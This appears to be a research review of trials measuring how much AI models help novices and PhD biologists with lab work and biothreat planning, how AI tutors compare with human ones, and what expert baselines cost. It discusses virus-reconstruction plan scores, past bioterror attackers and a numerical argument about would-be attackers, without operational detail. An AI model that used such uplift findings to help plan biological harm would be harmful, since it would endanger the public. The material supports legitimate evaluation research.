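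Benchmarks may also use cleaner data than scientists see in the laboratory. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks based on raw data. OpenAI said it built the test because existing ones use charts and images selected for scientific papers and may miss the failed experiments, unclear images and conflicting observations of ordinary work.

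Of the possible explanations, the age of the models matters most for what the trial implies today. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and participants received GPT-5 only in the last weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that ruined participants' plans, so a repeat of the trial would probably show a larger benefit in cloning. This is still a prediction, because better advice on a computer-based step doesn't show how many people would finish the hands-on lab work. If at most 41% of novices can complete that work, even perfect plans would leave most of them without a result.

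The trial's conditions could also have led it to understate or overstate how much a model would help elsewhere. The co-author writing for METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use models well, and that other companies may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. On the other hand, participants had a working laboratory, safety training and a stocked inventory, all of which a novice starting from nothing would have to arrange first.

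### Trials with trained biologists

The errors that made novices fail suggest that people with more training should benefit more, because they ask better questions and notice wrong answers. The first sizeable test was OpenAI's 2024 trial of GPT-4, with 50 biologists who had PhDs and 50 students who had taken some university biology. They wrote answers to questions about stages of creating a biological threat, using either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. The model raised the experts' accuracy scores by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25.

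*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes the overall effect as mild at most and not statistically significant. With 25 experts in each arm, though, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. The larger gain for experts is in the expected direction, but the trial was too small to establish it. The paper also cites a RAND exercise from the same period, which found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without a model.

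More recent models have done better in Anthropic's trials. In a trial for the 2025 system card of Claude Opus 4.5, PhD-level biologists wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and those with the model reportedly scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In the 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, the reported scores were 0.64 with a model and 0.37 without, in a trial of 33 people. Assuming two groups of about equal size and a standard deviation of 0.2, the gain of 0.27 would be almost four times its standard error. Even so, none of the plans reportedly counted as fully workable.

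The second ratio is 0.64/0.37, or about 1.7, which is lower than 1.97. The lower ratio doesn't show that the newer model helped less, because the tasks may have differed and a ratio also depends on how well people do without help. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests, computer-based tasks and laboratory work, and the same caution applies to comparing two written tests.

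Together, these trials suggest that a 2026 model can help a PhD-level biologist write a substantially better plan than they could with the internet alone. It is unknown whether this help carries over when the biologist carries out the plan in the laboratory. As of autumn 2026, there appears to be no published wet-lab trial that gave some trained biologists a model and others only the internet. Chan and colleagues report that junior researchers carried out successful gene-editing experiments using a system called CRISPR-GPT, but this doesn't show how the researchers would have done without it.

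Gains on written plans could understate or overstate how much a model helps experts in the laboratory. Experts have the manual skill that novices lack, so a better plan should help them more. But they also correct weak plans as they work. An omission that loses marks on paper may take an experienced biologist only a few minutes to fix at the bench, in which case the model's contribution to the plan would make little difference to the outcome.

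### Whose gains matter more?

For ordinary research, the gains to experts matter most, because trained scientists do nearly all of it. Whether the same is true for misuse is disputed, and most laboratory trials on misuse have tested novices.

One argument for testing experts is that people who know a field can get useful work out of a model before beginners can. If governments wait until novices succeed in a trial, models may already have been helping more capable people for a year or more. Some of the best-known attackers were not novices either. Members of Aum Shinrikyo with graduate training worked on its biological weapons, and the FBI concluded that a senior US Army biodefence researcher had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Someone like that may lack one particular technique or piece of knowledge, which a model can supply. Chan and colleagues expect specialists in neighbouring fields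 to use models to fill such gaps. They expect well-equipped groups to see relative gains that are smaller but could have larger consequences.

The reply is that there are far more novices. If one person in a million would try to cause mass harm, a country of 300 million people would have about 300 would-be attackers. If 200,000 of those people had a doctorate in biology, the expected number of attackers among them would be 0.2. The biologists would be the larger danger only if each attacker among them were more than about 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a novice attacker.

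Experts could be 1,500 times as likely to succeed as novices only if novices almost never succeeded. If novices succeeded one time in 100, even experts who always succeeded would be only 100 times as likely to do so. If novices succeeded one time in 100,000, an expert with a 2% chance would be 2,000 times as likely, and the experts would matter more. A model that raised the novices' chance even to one in 10,000 would make the novices matter more again. The argument from numbers therefore makes novice trials most important only once models begin to raise beginners' chances from near zero. In 2025, Active Site's participants still rarely succeeded, even though they worked on a simplified version of the task.

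The case for experts as an early warning also has a weakness. Chan and colleagues expect specialists working in their own field to gain mainly speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting. A trial might find that a model saves a virologist 40% of her time, which would be valuable to her laboratory but would be little evidence about whether the model can give anyone an ability they didn't have.

People with training between that of novices and experts may be the most informative to test. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with basic university training in biology may gain more than a complete novice. Such people are also far more numerous than specialists and easier to recruit. The co-author writing for METR wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now, but expects them to be substantially harder because expert teams are hard to hire and success at new research is hard to define.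 Active Site says its method could extend to PhD students, among other groups. These students could attempt the same five tasks, which already have a definition of success and a novice baseline.

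## Can a model teach a scientific subject as well as a human tutor?

In the few trials that directly compared language models with human tutors, students who learned with a model did about as well as those who learned with a tutor. The trials covered school mathematics and preparation for a graduate admissions test, and in the mathematics trial human tutors checked every message the model wrote. There seems to be no such trial in laboratory science.

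Teaching has to be measured separately from assistance, because a student who can run an experiment with help may not be able to run one alone. A tutoring trial therefore tests students before a period of tutoring and again afterwards, without help. Another test some weeks later shows how much they have retained, and new kinds of problems show whether they understood the method or only remembered the examples. The trial also needs a group without a tutor, because people improve through practice and through taking similar tests twice.

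In an invented example, three groups of students learn to interpret the results of a standard laboratory test. The first group has only a textbook. Helper A gives the second group answers on request, and helper B asks the third group questions and gives them hints.

| | Textbook only | Helper A | Helper B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Practice, with help | 45% | 85% | 65% |
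| Unaided test the next day | 43% | 42% | 55% |
| Unaided test a month later | 37% | 35% | 48% |
| New kind of problem, a month later | 25% | 24% | 35% |

Helper A is 20 points better as an assistant but 13 points worse as a tutor, so a trial that stopped after the practice session would lead to choosing the wrong tutor. Helper A's students improved by 12 points from the pre-test, but the textbook group improved by 13, so a trial without that group would also mislead by making helper A's teaching look successful.

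### Effect sizes and Bloom's two standard deviations

Education researchers use different tests, so they usually convert results into an effect size:

d = (average of the tutored group − average of the comparison group) / standard deviation of the scores

If scores in the example have a standard deviation of 20 points, helper B's effect relative to the textbook is (55 − 43)/20, or 0.6. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.4 moves an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 66th, and an effect of 2 moves the student to about the 98th. The same gain produces a larger effect when the students are more alike. If their scores had a standard deviation of only 10, the 12-point gain would be an effect of 1.2.

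The best-known estimate of the effect of human tutoring is two standard deviations, which the psychologist Benjamin Bloom claimed in 1984. It came from the dissertations of two of his doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Paul von Hippel reread both for *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) and found small, well-designed experiments that did produce effects of that size. But the children spent three weeks on probability or map-making, which were new to them, and took tests on exactly that material. The tutored children also got about an hour more teaching a week, through extra quizzes, corrections and retests.

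A third group had ordinary lessons with quizzes and corrections but no tutor, and it gained about 1.1 standard deviations. That leaves roughly 0.9 for the tutoring itself. *Efficacy of a Computer Tutor that Models Expert Human Tutors* (Olney, D'Mello and colleagues, 2025) does the same subtraction with the average effects from the two dissertations and gets 1.91 − 1.06 = 0.85. Both calculations assume that the benefits of tutoring and repeated testing are additive.

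Most human tutoring has a smaller effect. *What Impacts Should We Expect from Tutoring at Scale?* (Kraft, Schueler and Falken, 2024) combined 265 randomised trials of human tutoring in schools and found an average effect of 0.42. Among American programmes that used independent standardised tests, the average was 0.21 for those with 400 to 999 students and 0.16 for those with 1,000 or more. The effect may shrink partly because larger programmes are implemented less well, and partly because their students' scores vary more, which makes the same gain a smaller effect.

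The type of test matters about as much as the size of the programme. An older review that von Hippel cites found an average tutoring effect of 0.84 on tests written by the researchers, but 0.27 on broader standardised tests. A model with an effect of 0.8 on a quiz about yesterday's lesson has therefore not necessarily outperformed human tutors with an effect of 0.3 on a state examination.

### Computer tutors before language models

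In 2011, Kurt VanLehn reviewed research comparing human tutors with computer programs, and he presented the main results in a 2012 talk, *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*. Human tutoring had an average effect of 0.79 compared with no tutoring. Programs that gave hints and feedback on each step of a student's solution, which he called step-based, had an effect of 0.76. Programs that commented only on final answers had an effect of 0.31.

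These averages suggest that human tutors are hardly better than good programs, but they come from different studies with different students and tests. In ten direct comparisons, human tutors were ahead of step-based programs by 0.21 on average, and three of the differences were statistically reliable. Programs that also discussed the reasoning behind each step did no worse than human tutors, who were 0.12 behind in five comparisons. VanLehn proposed that more frequent interaction stops helping much once a student gets feedback on every step. That would explain how a program with no real understanding of its students could teach almost as well as a person.

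Olney and colleagues provide the closest comparison in biology. In 2011 they tested Guru, a program that taught cell biology through a scripted dialogue modelled on 50 hours of expert tutoring. Thirty-four American tenth-graders (aged about 15) alternated between Guru and a human tutor over nine weeks, in sessions of about 35 minutes. The human tutors were four biology students or recent graduates with one day of tutor training. They taught small groups, while each student used Guru alone. The baseline was topics that the same students had covered only in class.

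| Average score | Guru | Human tutor | Class only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | 41% | 43% | 44% |
| Test straight after the session | 64% | 63% | 49% |
| Delayed test, one to two weeks later | 55% | 56% | 40% |

Students forgot some of what they had learned in every condition, but tutoring's lead of about 15 points over class teaching remained after the delay. Guru and the human tutors produced almost the same results throughout, although 34 students are too few to rule out a moderate difference. Olney and colleagues rank the gains (effects of 0.71 for Guru and 0.66 for the human tutors) among the very largest in the literature. But those effects compare students with their own pre-test scores, while most earlier effects compare tutoring with ordinary teaching. Measured against the class-only topics, the effects were 0.50 for Guru and 0.44 for the human tutors.

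The tutors in this trial knew biology but were not experienced teachers. Nor were the tutors behind Bloom's claim, who were undergraduates training to teach. This may matter less than it seems, because in one of the reviews that Olney and colleagues cite, trained tutors had an effect of 0.41 and untrained ones 0.36. But it does mean that a system described as "as good as a human tutor" has seldom been shown to be as good as an expert one.

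### Language models and practice scores

The clearest evidence that AI can assist students without teaching them comes from mathematics classes in Turkey. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) studied nearly a thousand secondary-school students who practised with one of two versions of GPT-4 or with only their usual materials, such as the textbook. GPT Base worked like an ordinary chatbot, while GPT Tutor used input from teachers and was instructed to give hints instead of answers. All the students then took an exam without AI.

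According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than with the usual materials, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than students who never had access. These are relative differences, so if the comparison group had averaged 60%, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50%. Bastani and colleagues found that students used GPT Base as a "crutch", and that GPT Tutor's safeguards largely removed the harm.

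The practice gains didn't carry over to the exam, though. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a survey of such trials, gives the exam effects as −0.19 for GPT Base and −0.01 for GPT Tutor. Students with GPT Tutor scored more than twice as high in practice as the comparison group, which used a textbook, but no better on the exam. An evaluator who saw only the practice scores would have ranked GPT Tutor first by a wide margin.

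A small trial in medicine showed a similar but weaker pattern. In *Curriculum-Aligned Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students* (2026), students prepared one case with a custom version of ChatGPT and another by traditional study. Teachers gave higher marks for the written preparation done with the model (10.3 against 9.4 out of 12, an effect size of 0.71) and for the discussion that followed. On a later memory test, students averaged 1.7 out of 2 on the case prepared with the model and 1.5 on the other, a difference that just missed statistical significance (P = 0.052). Because the test had only two marks, it was too crude to show how much of the benefit lasted.

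### What the model was compared with

People often quote trials of AI tutors side by side even though the comparison groups were taught very differently. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* includes only studies that compare students who had AI with students who did not. In Berlin, for example, 334 university students read extracts from an economics textbook with or without a GPT-4 tutor, and a 2026 trial of Google's LearnLM tested 1,423 mathematics students. Such trials can show that a model is better than nothing, or better than a book, but a human tutor might have helped the same students more.

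*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) describes a randomised trial of Medly, an AI platform that helps British pupils practise written answers for the science exams they take at 16. The comparison group revised on their own, so even a large advantage for Medly would be weak evidence of how it compares with a teacher who reads the same answers.

The physics trial at Harvard University set a higher standard by comparing an AI tutor with a class in which students work on problems together while the instructor gives feedback (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025, *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*). The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, reports 194 students in two groups that each had two lessons. Students learned significantly more with the AI tutor, and in less time. In a 2026 conference abstract, Miller and Kestin describe the gains as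 "approaching a standard deviation".

This is a large effect against a good class, but the AI had a lot of help from the instructors. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, reported that Kestin gave the AI the feedback notes he had prepared for the class, and that it had instructions to make students try a problem before it revealed the answer. The students also worked on the same activities in both conditions. The result therefore shows what individual attention adds to well-prepared teaching material. Harvard compared the AI with one instructor shared by a whole class, so a person giving the same individual attention might have done as well. Two lessons are also too few to show whether students would keep learning faster over a term.

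### Direct comparisons with human tutors

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* reports the most detailed comparison with human tutors, which Google and the education company Eedi ran in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. Of the 165 pupils, aged 13 to 15, 91 received a prewritten hint when they got a mathematics question wrong. The other 74 entered a chat, and each time the platform randomly chose either a human tutor or the model LearnLM to write the messages. Pupils then retried the question, tried others on the same topic if they were still wrong, and moved on to the next topic.

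| Pupils who answered correctly | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a supervising tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any question on the topic after help | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The human tutors' lead over a written hint shrank from 26 points on the retried question to less than five on the next topic. Much of the benefit of a tutor's help evidently doesn't carry over to the next topic, even when the tutor is a qualified teacher. LearnLM's lead over the human tutors grew from about two points to 5.5. The trial's report calls this a clear advantage, which is too strong, because the 95% interval runs from −1.4 to 12.4 points. The report estimates a 93.6% probability that LearnLM was better by any amount.

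The comparison was also between a tutor working alone and a tutor working with a model. Supervisors sent about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 draft messages unchanged and found five factual errors. Pace was the most common reason for edits (44%), often because the model kept asking probing questions after a pupil had understood or lost patience. Without supervision, the model might have made those pupils give up. The platform also gave LearnLM the misconception behind each wrong answer, so the model didn't have to work out what the pupil was thinking, which is a large part of a tutor's job.

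The source of help could change from one session to the next, so the trial can't show the effect of months with one kind of tutor. Several supervisors said they had picked up teaching ideas from the model. If they used those ideas when tutoring alone, LearnLM's measured advantage would be smaller than its real one.

*StudentBench* avoided the problem of supervision by testing AI tutors that worked without a supervisor. Over two months in summer 2026, it compared GRE preparation with these tutors, with human tutors who taught one-to-one by video call, and with no tutoring. The AI tutors ran on several models, each with one set of instructions for planning lessons and another for teaching them. AI and human tutoring produced equivalent learning gains, within the chosen margin of a quarter of a standard deviation.

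That margin is fairly wide for tutoring. It is a quarter of the standard deviation of students' gains, which usually vary less than their scores. If scores before and after tutoring had the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, the margin would be about 0.16 standard deviations of the scores, as large as the average effect Kraft and colleagues found for the largest human tutoring programmes. The result rules out a big advantage for either kind of tutor, but one could still be better than the other by a useful amount.

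### From schoolwork to research skills

School mathematics and the GRE suit tutoring by a model because each question has a known answer and the common mistakes are familiar. VanLehn pointed out that older computer tutors needed experts to work out the expected steps beforehand. They could help a student explain why the sky is blue, but not why blues music is popular. A language model can discuss either question, but someone still has to judge whether its teaching is right, and in research there may be no agreed answer to check it against.

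A research supervisor also decides what a student needs to learn next. Olney and colleagues observed that the best human tutors adjust the content to the student instead of following a plan. They argue that trials that fix the topics and test questions in advance put such tutors at a disadvantage. This disadvantage would be greater in research, where the most useful lessons are often habits. In the machine-learning trial described earlier, the strongest researchers began by measuring how much their results varied by chance. A supervisor might spend months getting a student to do this, and a multiple-choice test would hardly measure that habit.

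In the lab, an expert also demonstrates, watches and corrects. The surgical trials are the best available evidence on this hands-on teaching, and newer results resemble the earlier ones. *Real-Time Intelligent Coaching Versus Human Expert Instruction in Surgical Skills Training* (2026) reviews a trial in which Sun and colleagues assigned 124 medical students to an AI tutor, a human tutor or practice on their own. The trial found no significant difference between the AI and human tutors. But a chatbot lacks the movement data that AI surgical tutors get from a simulator.

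Fazlollahi and colleagues asked the 23 students who had used their AI program how they would like to learn. Twenty-two wanted both the program and an expert, one preferred the program alone, and nobody preferred the expert alone. The students had not tried the expert's teaching, so their answers reflect what they felt the program lacked more than a comparison of the two.

School and undergraduate results therefore apply most directly to the parts of scientific training that resemble schoolwork, such as statistics, concentration calculations and the theory behind a method. They are weak evidence about teaching someone to choose experiments, and even weaker evidence about teaching them to handle cells.

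### A tutoring trial for laboratory skills

The Active Site trial measured assistance rather than teaching, because participants kept their models until the end. A tutoring trial could use some of the same harmless basic tasks, such as measuring liquids and keeping a common cell line alive, but would take away the model or tutor before the scored tests. Novices would train for the same number of hours with a model, with a human tutor at the bench, or with only written instructions and videos.

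| Stage | What participants do | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-test | Measure liquids and plan a simple experiment, without help | Starting skill |
| Training | Practise the procedure with their assigned help | Performance with an assistant |
| Unaided test | Repeat the procedure alone | Learning |
| Delayed test | Repeat it alone a month later | Retention |
| New problem | Carry out a related procedure, or find a deliberate fault in the familiar one | Understanding |

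Instruments can measure much of a student's handling skill. A hundred microlitres of water weighs about 100 milligrams, so a balance can be used to check pipetting. If ten transfers average 98 milligrams and rarely vary by more than one milligram, the student is consistent and probably needs only a small correction. If they average exactly 100 but range from 90 to 110, the student's technique is poor despite the correct average. Planning and handling need separate scores, as they do in a trial of assistance.

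The unaided test needs a rule about notes. Working scientists follow written protocols, so banning them would make it a test of memory. But a student who had copied out the model's instructions would still have some of the model's help. Giving every student the same standard protocol for the familiar procedure, and none for the new problem, would remove most of that advantage.

The choice of human tutor also affects the result. A leading researcher who seldom teaches could be a worse tutor than a technician who has run practical classes for ten years. The school studies found little benefit from training tutors, but they tested explanation far more than demonstration. A trial with both kinds of tutor could show whether teaching experience matters more for laboratory work.

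Some laboratories may care less about unaided skill, since their scientists will have a model at work. For them, a final test could let students use the model again, but with a few errors planted in its advice, such as a wrong dilution or an unsuitable material. Students who had learned the subject should catch more of these errors than students who had only learned to follow instructions. Bad plans ruined many attempts in the Active Site trial, so the ability to spot bad advice may be the most useful thing a tutor can teach someone who will keep working with a model.

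## What do expert baselines cost, and can they be made cheaper?

A small expert baseline on a computer-based biology test can cost less than $10,000 in pay. For research tasks that take a specialist a week or more, a baseline can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Evaluators can spend less in several ways, but each introduces its own error. Even a good baseline becomes less useful as models improve and scientists change how they work.

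### What ABC-Bench paid

Liu and colleagues paid ABC-Bench's biologists $200 for each task they finished, provided they made a reasonable effort. The published averages use 34 submissions across the three tasks, which comes to $6,800. The biologists spent 175 hours in total, so they earned about $39 an hour. However, 34 submissions could take at most 170 hours under the five-hour limit, so the total probably includes the two incomplete submissions that Liu and colleagues left out of the averages. If they paid for those as well, they spent $7,200, or about $41 an hour.

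The nine experts on the robot task cost only $1,800 and were enough to show that most of the models were far ahead. By the earlier calculation, detecting a gap of 0.10 would take about 58 experts and cost $11,600. The same precision on all three tasks would take 244 submissions and nearly 1,200 hours of work, and would cost $48,800. Halving the detectable gap takes four times as many people, so detecting a gap of 0.05 on the robot task alone would cost about $46,000. It would also require recruiting more than 200 biologists who can program, which may be harder than raising the money.

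### Costs beyond pay

The first cost is recruitment. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work from 44 occupations, required at least four years of experience and put applicants through a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *PaperBench* (2025), which asks AI agents to reproduce machine-learning papers from scratch, screened CVs and set a technical test. If an evaluator spends an hour on each of four applicants for every person hired, and that hour costs $50, recruitment adds $200 per expert, as much as ABC-Bench paid for a finished task.

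Preparation can cost more than recruitment. Participants do 4 to 16 hours of paid reading before a TasteVal task, which would cost about $480 to $1,900 per person at the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn use for salaries.

Supervision takes staff time. Kwa and colleagues recorded their baseliners' screens and voices and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools. Reviewing 175 hours of recordings at four times normal speed would take about 44 hours.

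Grading costs almost nothing when software can check the answers, as in ABC-Bench, but it can also be the largest expense. The 220 public GDPval tasks take a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, so the human baseline represents about 1,480 hours and $79,000. Patwardhan and colleagues use times that the professionals reported and other experts checked. Other professionals then compare each model's work with the human version. Each comparison takes over an hour, and the main results use nine per task for each model, so grading one model takes about 2,000 hours, more than the human work took.

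Automated graders reduce this cost but are somewhat less accurate. GDPval's grader agrees with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agree with each other 71% of the time. For PaperBench, expert grading took tens of hours per paper. A model did it for $66 per paper and agreed with the human grader on about 83% of the individual requirements.

Laboratory work adds the costs of materials, equipment and staff. Published budgets for laboratory trials are hard to find, but participants' hours give a rough idea of the expense. The Active Site trial offered 153 novices up to 39 four-hour sessions each. That is nearly 24,000 hours, more than 130 times the total for ABC-Bench. At $28 an hour, the lower rate in the Scale AI and SecureBio study, participants' pay alone could reach $670,000.

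### Longer tasks

For a panel of a given size, total pay is proportional to the length of the task. The table below shows the cost of a panel of 58 at ABC-Bench's rate of about $40 an hour and at TasteVal's $119, assuming experts' scores vary as much as they did on the robot task.

| Length of one attempt | Total hours | Pay at $40 an hour | Pay at $119 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 14.5 | $580 | $1,700 |
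| 5 hours | 290 | $11,600 | $35,000 |
| One week (40 hours) | 2,320 | $93,000 | $276,000 |
| One month (167 hours) | 9,686 | $387,000 | $1.15 million |

McCaslin and colleagues accept a cost estimate as a reason for not publishing a baseline. Given these figures, cost is a weak justification for a set of short questions but a reasonable one for a month-long project.

Failed attempts raise the cost further when evaluators want to know how long a task takes, because only successful attempts give a usable time. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. Nearly all of those hours went on the longer tasks, where only 286 attempts succeeded, so each usable time took almost nine hours of work. At $40 to $119 an hour, all the attempts together would cost about $100,000 to $300,000. *Think Fast* (2026), which estimates how long a task models can do without writing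 out their reasoning, likewise kept only the 495 correct attempts out of 733.

### What the models cost on the same tasks

A single attempt by a model is much cheaper than one by a person.

| Test | One human attempt | One model attempt |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval | $361 | about $0.76 (GPT-5) |
| TasteVal | $9,123 | $282 (Claude Opus 5.5) |
| PaperBench | Up to four weeks, part-time | $400 (o1, 12 hours) |

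On TasteVal, the model costs about 3% as much as the expert. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, finds roughly the same ratio for tasks at which models succeed half the time, and finds that the ratio has not risen as models have taken on longer tasks.

The GDPval ratio, 474 to one, leaves out the work of checking the model's answer. A professional needs 109 minutes to review it, at a cost of $86, and often has to redo the task. Patwardhan and colleagues judged GPT-5's work better than the human's 39% of the time. If a professional tries the model once and does the task personally in the other 61% of cases, the expected cost is

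$0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361 = $307

The saving shrinks from 474 times to about 1.2 times. The lower figure probably understates the benefit of using the model, because some of the losing answers were still usable, but it also leaves out the cost of serious mistakes that the reviewer misses.

An evaluator can end up spending more on models than on people, because a human baseline is bought once while every new model needs its own runs. Running o1 three times on each of PaperBench's 20 papers would cost $24,000, plus about $4,000 for automated grading. TasteVal's 24 experts cost about $219,000 if each made one attempt, while testing 20 models six times on all eight tasks would cost $271,000 if every run were as expensive as Opus 5.5's.

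### Fewer questions and shorter attempts

The simplest way to cut costs is to give each expert only part of the test. Suppose 12 experts each have time for 13 questions on a test of 156. If they all answer the same 13, a score of 40% has a standard error of about 14 points from the choice of questions alone. If each answers a different 13, the panel covers the whole test for the same pay, and the standard error falls to about 4 points.

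Splitting the test this way makes the estimate of the experts' average more precise but each expert's own score less precise. If the experts' true abilities have a standard deviation of 10 points, luck in the questions widens the standard deviation of their scores to about 17. The 80th percentile then appears about 14 points above the average instead of eight, so a safety threshold based on it would be roughly six points too high. With the same spread in ability but 52 questions each, as on OpenAI's TroubleshootingBench, the threshold would be about two points too high.

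PaperBench reduced baseline costs in two other ways. First, it collected human attempts on only four of its 20 papers. It assigned people to the papers they felt most confident about, which favours the humans, so their scores are weak evidence of how they would do on the other 16. Second, three people started each paper, but only the one who was ahead after a week continued for the rest of the four weeks. This cut the maximum from 48 person-weeks to 24, but risked dropping a slow starter who would have finished ahead. Human scores in PaperBench rose slowly at first, perhaps because people were still absorbing the paper, and overtook o1 only after 24 hours of work.

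### Estimates in place of attempts

An expert who reads a task for 15 minutes and estimates how long it would take costs about 3% as much as one who spends eight hours doing it. But collecting more estimates doesn't help if they are all wrong in the same direction. Kwa and colleagues found that expert annotators underestimated how long contractors would need for the easiest problems in a software bug-fixing test. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* reports that no baseliner had completed the contributor's task. METR's time estimate therefore relied mainly on the hours one tester had reported.

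Evaluators can correct this kind of error by timing a random sample of tasks. For example, if they pay experts to attempt 15 of 100 tasks and the real times average 1.6 times the estimates, they can multiply the other 85 estimates by 1.6. This works only if the ratio is about the same for short and long tasks, so the sample has to include some long ones, which uses up much of the saving.

Estimated scores need the same check. A panel that predicts its colleagues would score 60% may be overestimating them, because questions look easier with the marking guide open.

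### Adaptive testing and recruitment

In an adaptive test, a computer chooses each question based on the answers so far. Under item response theory, if all questions are equally discriminating, the information a question gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This product is 0.25 for a question with a 50% chance and 0.09 for one with a 90% chance, so well-chosen questions can give as much information as nearly three times as many easy ones.

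The computer needs an estimate in advance of how hard each question is for people. If that estimate comes from AI models' results, the computer may give experts questions that are far too easy or too hard. It can also misjudge their ability, because it scores each answer using the wrong difficulty.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) examines a related problem, whether a small set of tasks chosen using some agents' results also works for agents of a different design. One of its leaderboards has 101 agents built on 23 kinds of supporting software, which is plenty of data for such a check. A panel of a dozen biologists would provide far less. Adaptive selection also helps little with five-hour tasks, since an expert may do only one or two.

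Adjusting the number of experts as results come in is more useful. An evaluator could start with nine on the robot task, stop if the model leads by 0.80, and recruit the other 49 only if the result is close. Stopping early saves $9,800. However, testing at both nine and 58 experts with the usual 5% threshold raises the chance of a false alarm to about 9%. Setting a much stricter threshold for the first check beforehand solves this problem with little downside, since a lead of 0.80 would still pass it.

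### Pooling and sharing

Evaluators can make up for a small panel by using experts' results on similar tests. In an invented example, nine experts average 0.20 on a new task, with a standard error of 0.09. Earlier tests of the same kind suggest that such experts usually score about 0.40, give or take 0.12. Weighting each figure by its precision gives a combined estimate of 0.27, with a standard error of 0.07. That is about as precise as the average from a panel of 14, so the earlier results save the evaluator the cost of five more experts, which is $1,000 at ABC-Bench's rate.

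If the new task is harder than the old ones, however, the combined estimate is seven points too high, and its smaller standard error makes it look more reliable than it is. Pooling is safest when the same people have taken several of the tests, because their results show whether the tests differ in difficulty.

Sharing a baseline between organisations saves more money and needs no such assumption. Five developers who split the $48,800 for a more precise ABC-Bench baseline would pay less than $10,000 each. Several large developers already use ABC-Bench in their model reports. Shared data can also be reused in other research. For example, *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) uses the 220 public GDPval tasks, with experts' finished work and recorded times, to compare the economic value of AI output with the energy the AI consumes.

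When developers share a baseline, one bad expert panel can mislead all of them. Developers also have to run their models under the same conditions the experts had, or the comparison won't be fair. Each extra organisation that holds dual-use questions is another place they could leak from. A trusted evaluator could avoid this risk by keeping the questions and testing each developer's model itself.

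### Predicting human times from model results

One substitute uses no new human attempts. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used item response theory to estimate the difficulty of software, machine-learning, cybersecurity and office tasks from whether AI models completed them. For 170 tasks, these estimates matched METR's human times well (R² = 0.81), and people took about 2.26 times as long for each extra unit of difficulty. This relationship can be used to predict the human time for each task in a new test.

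On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges with known human solving times, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two of the actual time. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro consistently guessed too high when asked to estimate the times from the task descriptions. But a factor of two is a wide margin, since a task predicted to take four hours could take anywhere from two to eight. The predictions explained less than half of the variation in actual times (R² = 0.45), though they did better than the alternatives.

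*BRIDGE* leaves out Cybench tasks that no model completed, because their difficulty can't be estimated reliably. Human completion times would be most informative for these tasks, since they show what people can still do that models can't.

A deeper problem is that the method is circular, because it assumes that tasks that are hard for models take people a long time. An expert baseline is partly meant to find exceptions, such as writing a laboratory protocol. If every model can write the protocol, the method will predict that people write it quickly, and the exception will disappear from the data. Predicted times are therefore useful for roughly describing a new software test, but not as evidence of how models compare with experts. The method also doesn't predict experts' scores, and nobody seems to have tested it on laboratory science.

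### Why baselines go out of date

Saturation is the most visible reason. Two models have scored 1.00 on ABC-Bench's robot task, where experts scored 0.20, so a better estimate of the expert score would now reveal little about those models. GDPval avoids a maximum score by comparing pairs of work to see which is better, and Patwardhan and colleagues suggest that work from stronger models could eventually replace the human work as the standard. The test would still rank models, but it would no longer show how they compare with a professional.

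Experts' working habits are changing too. PaperBench let its participants use ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot. The baseliners on METR's eight-hour research tasks also had AI tools, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have inflated their scores. Such scores measure a person working with a particular model, so they start to become outdated when the next model comes out.

*Joules-to-GDP* deals with this by keeping two human references for each task, an expert working alone and an expert using AI. Its main results use the first because it doesn't depend on any particular model. For a laboratory deciding whether to let a model work without supervision, the expert with AI is the more realistic alternative, but that baseline has to be renewed regularly. Repeating ABC-Bench's panel twice a year would cost about $13,600 in pay, which is affordable, but a TasteVal panel on the same schedule would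 cost over $400,000.

Unaided experts may also become harder to find. A biologist who now writes all her code with a model might refuse a five-hour task without one, or do it worse than she would have three years ago. Those who still volunteer may not be typical of their field. Checking that experts work without AI also gets harder, so more of them may need supervision in person. One supervisor paid $30 an hour to watch four experts would add $7.50 to each expert's hourly cost, or about a fifth of ABC-Bench's rate, excluding travel.

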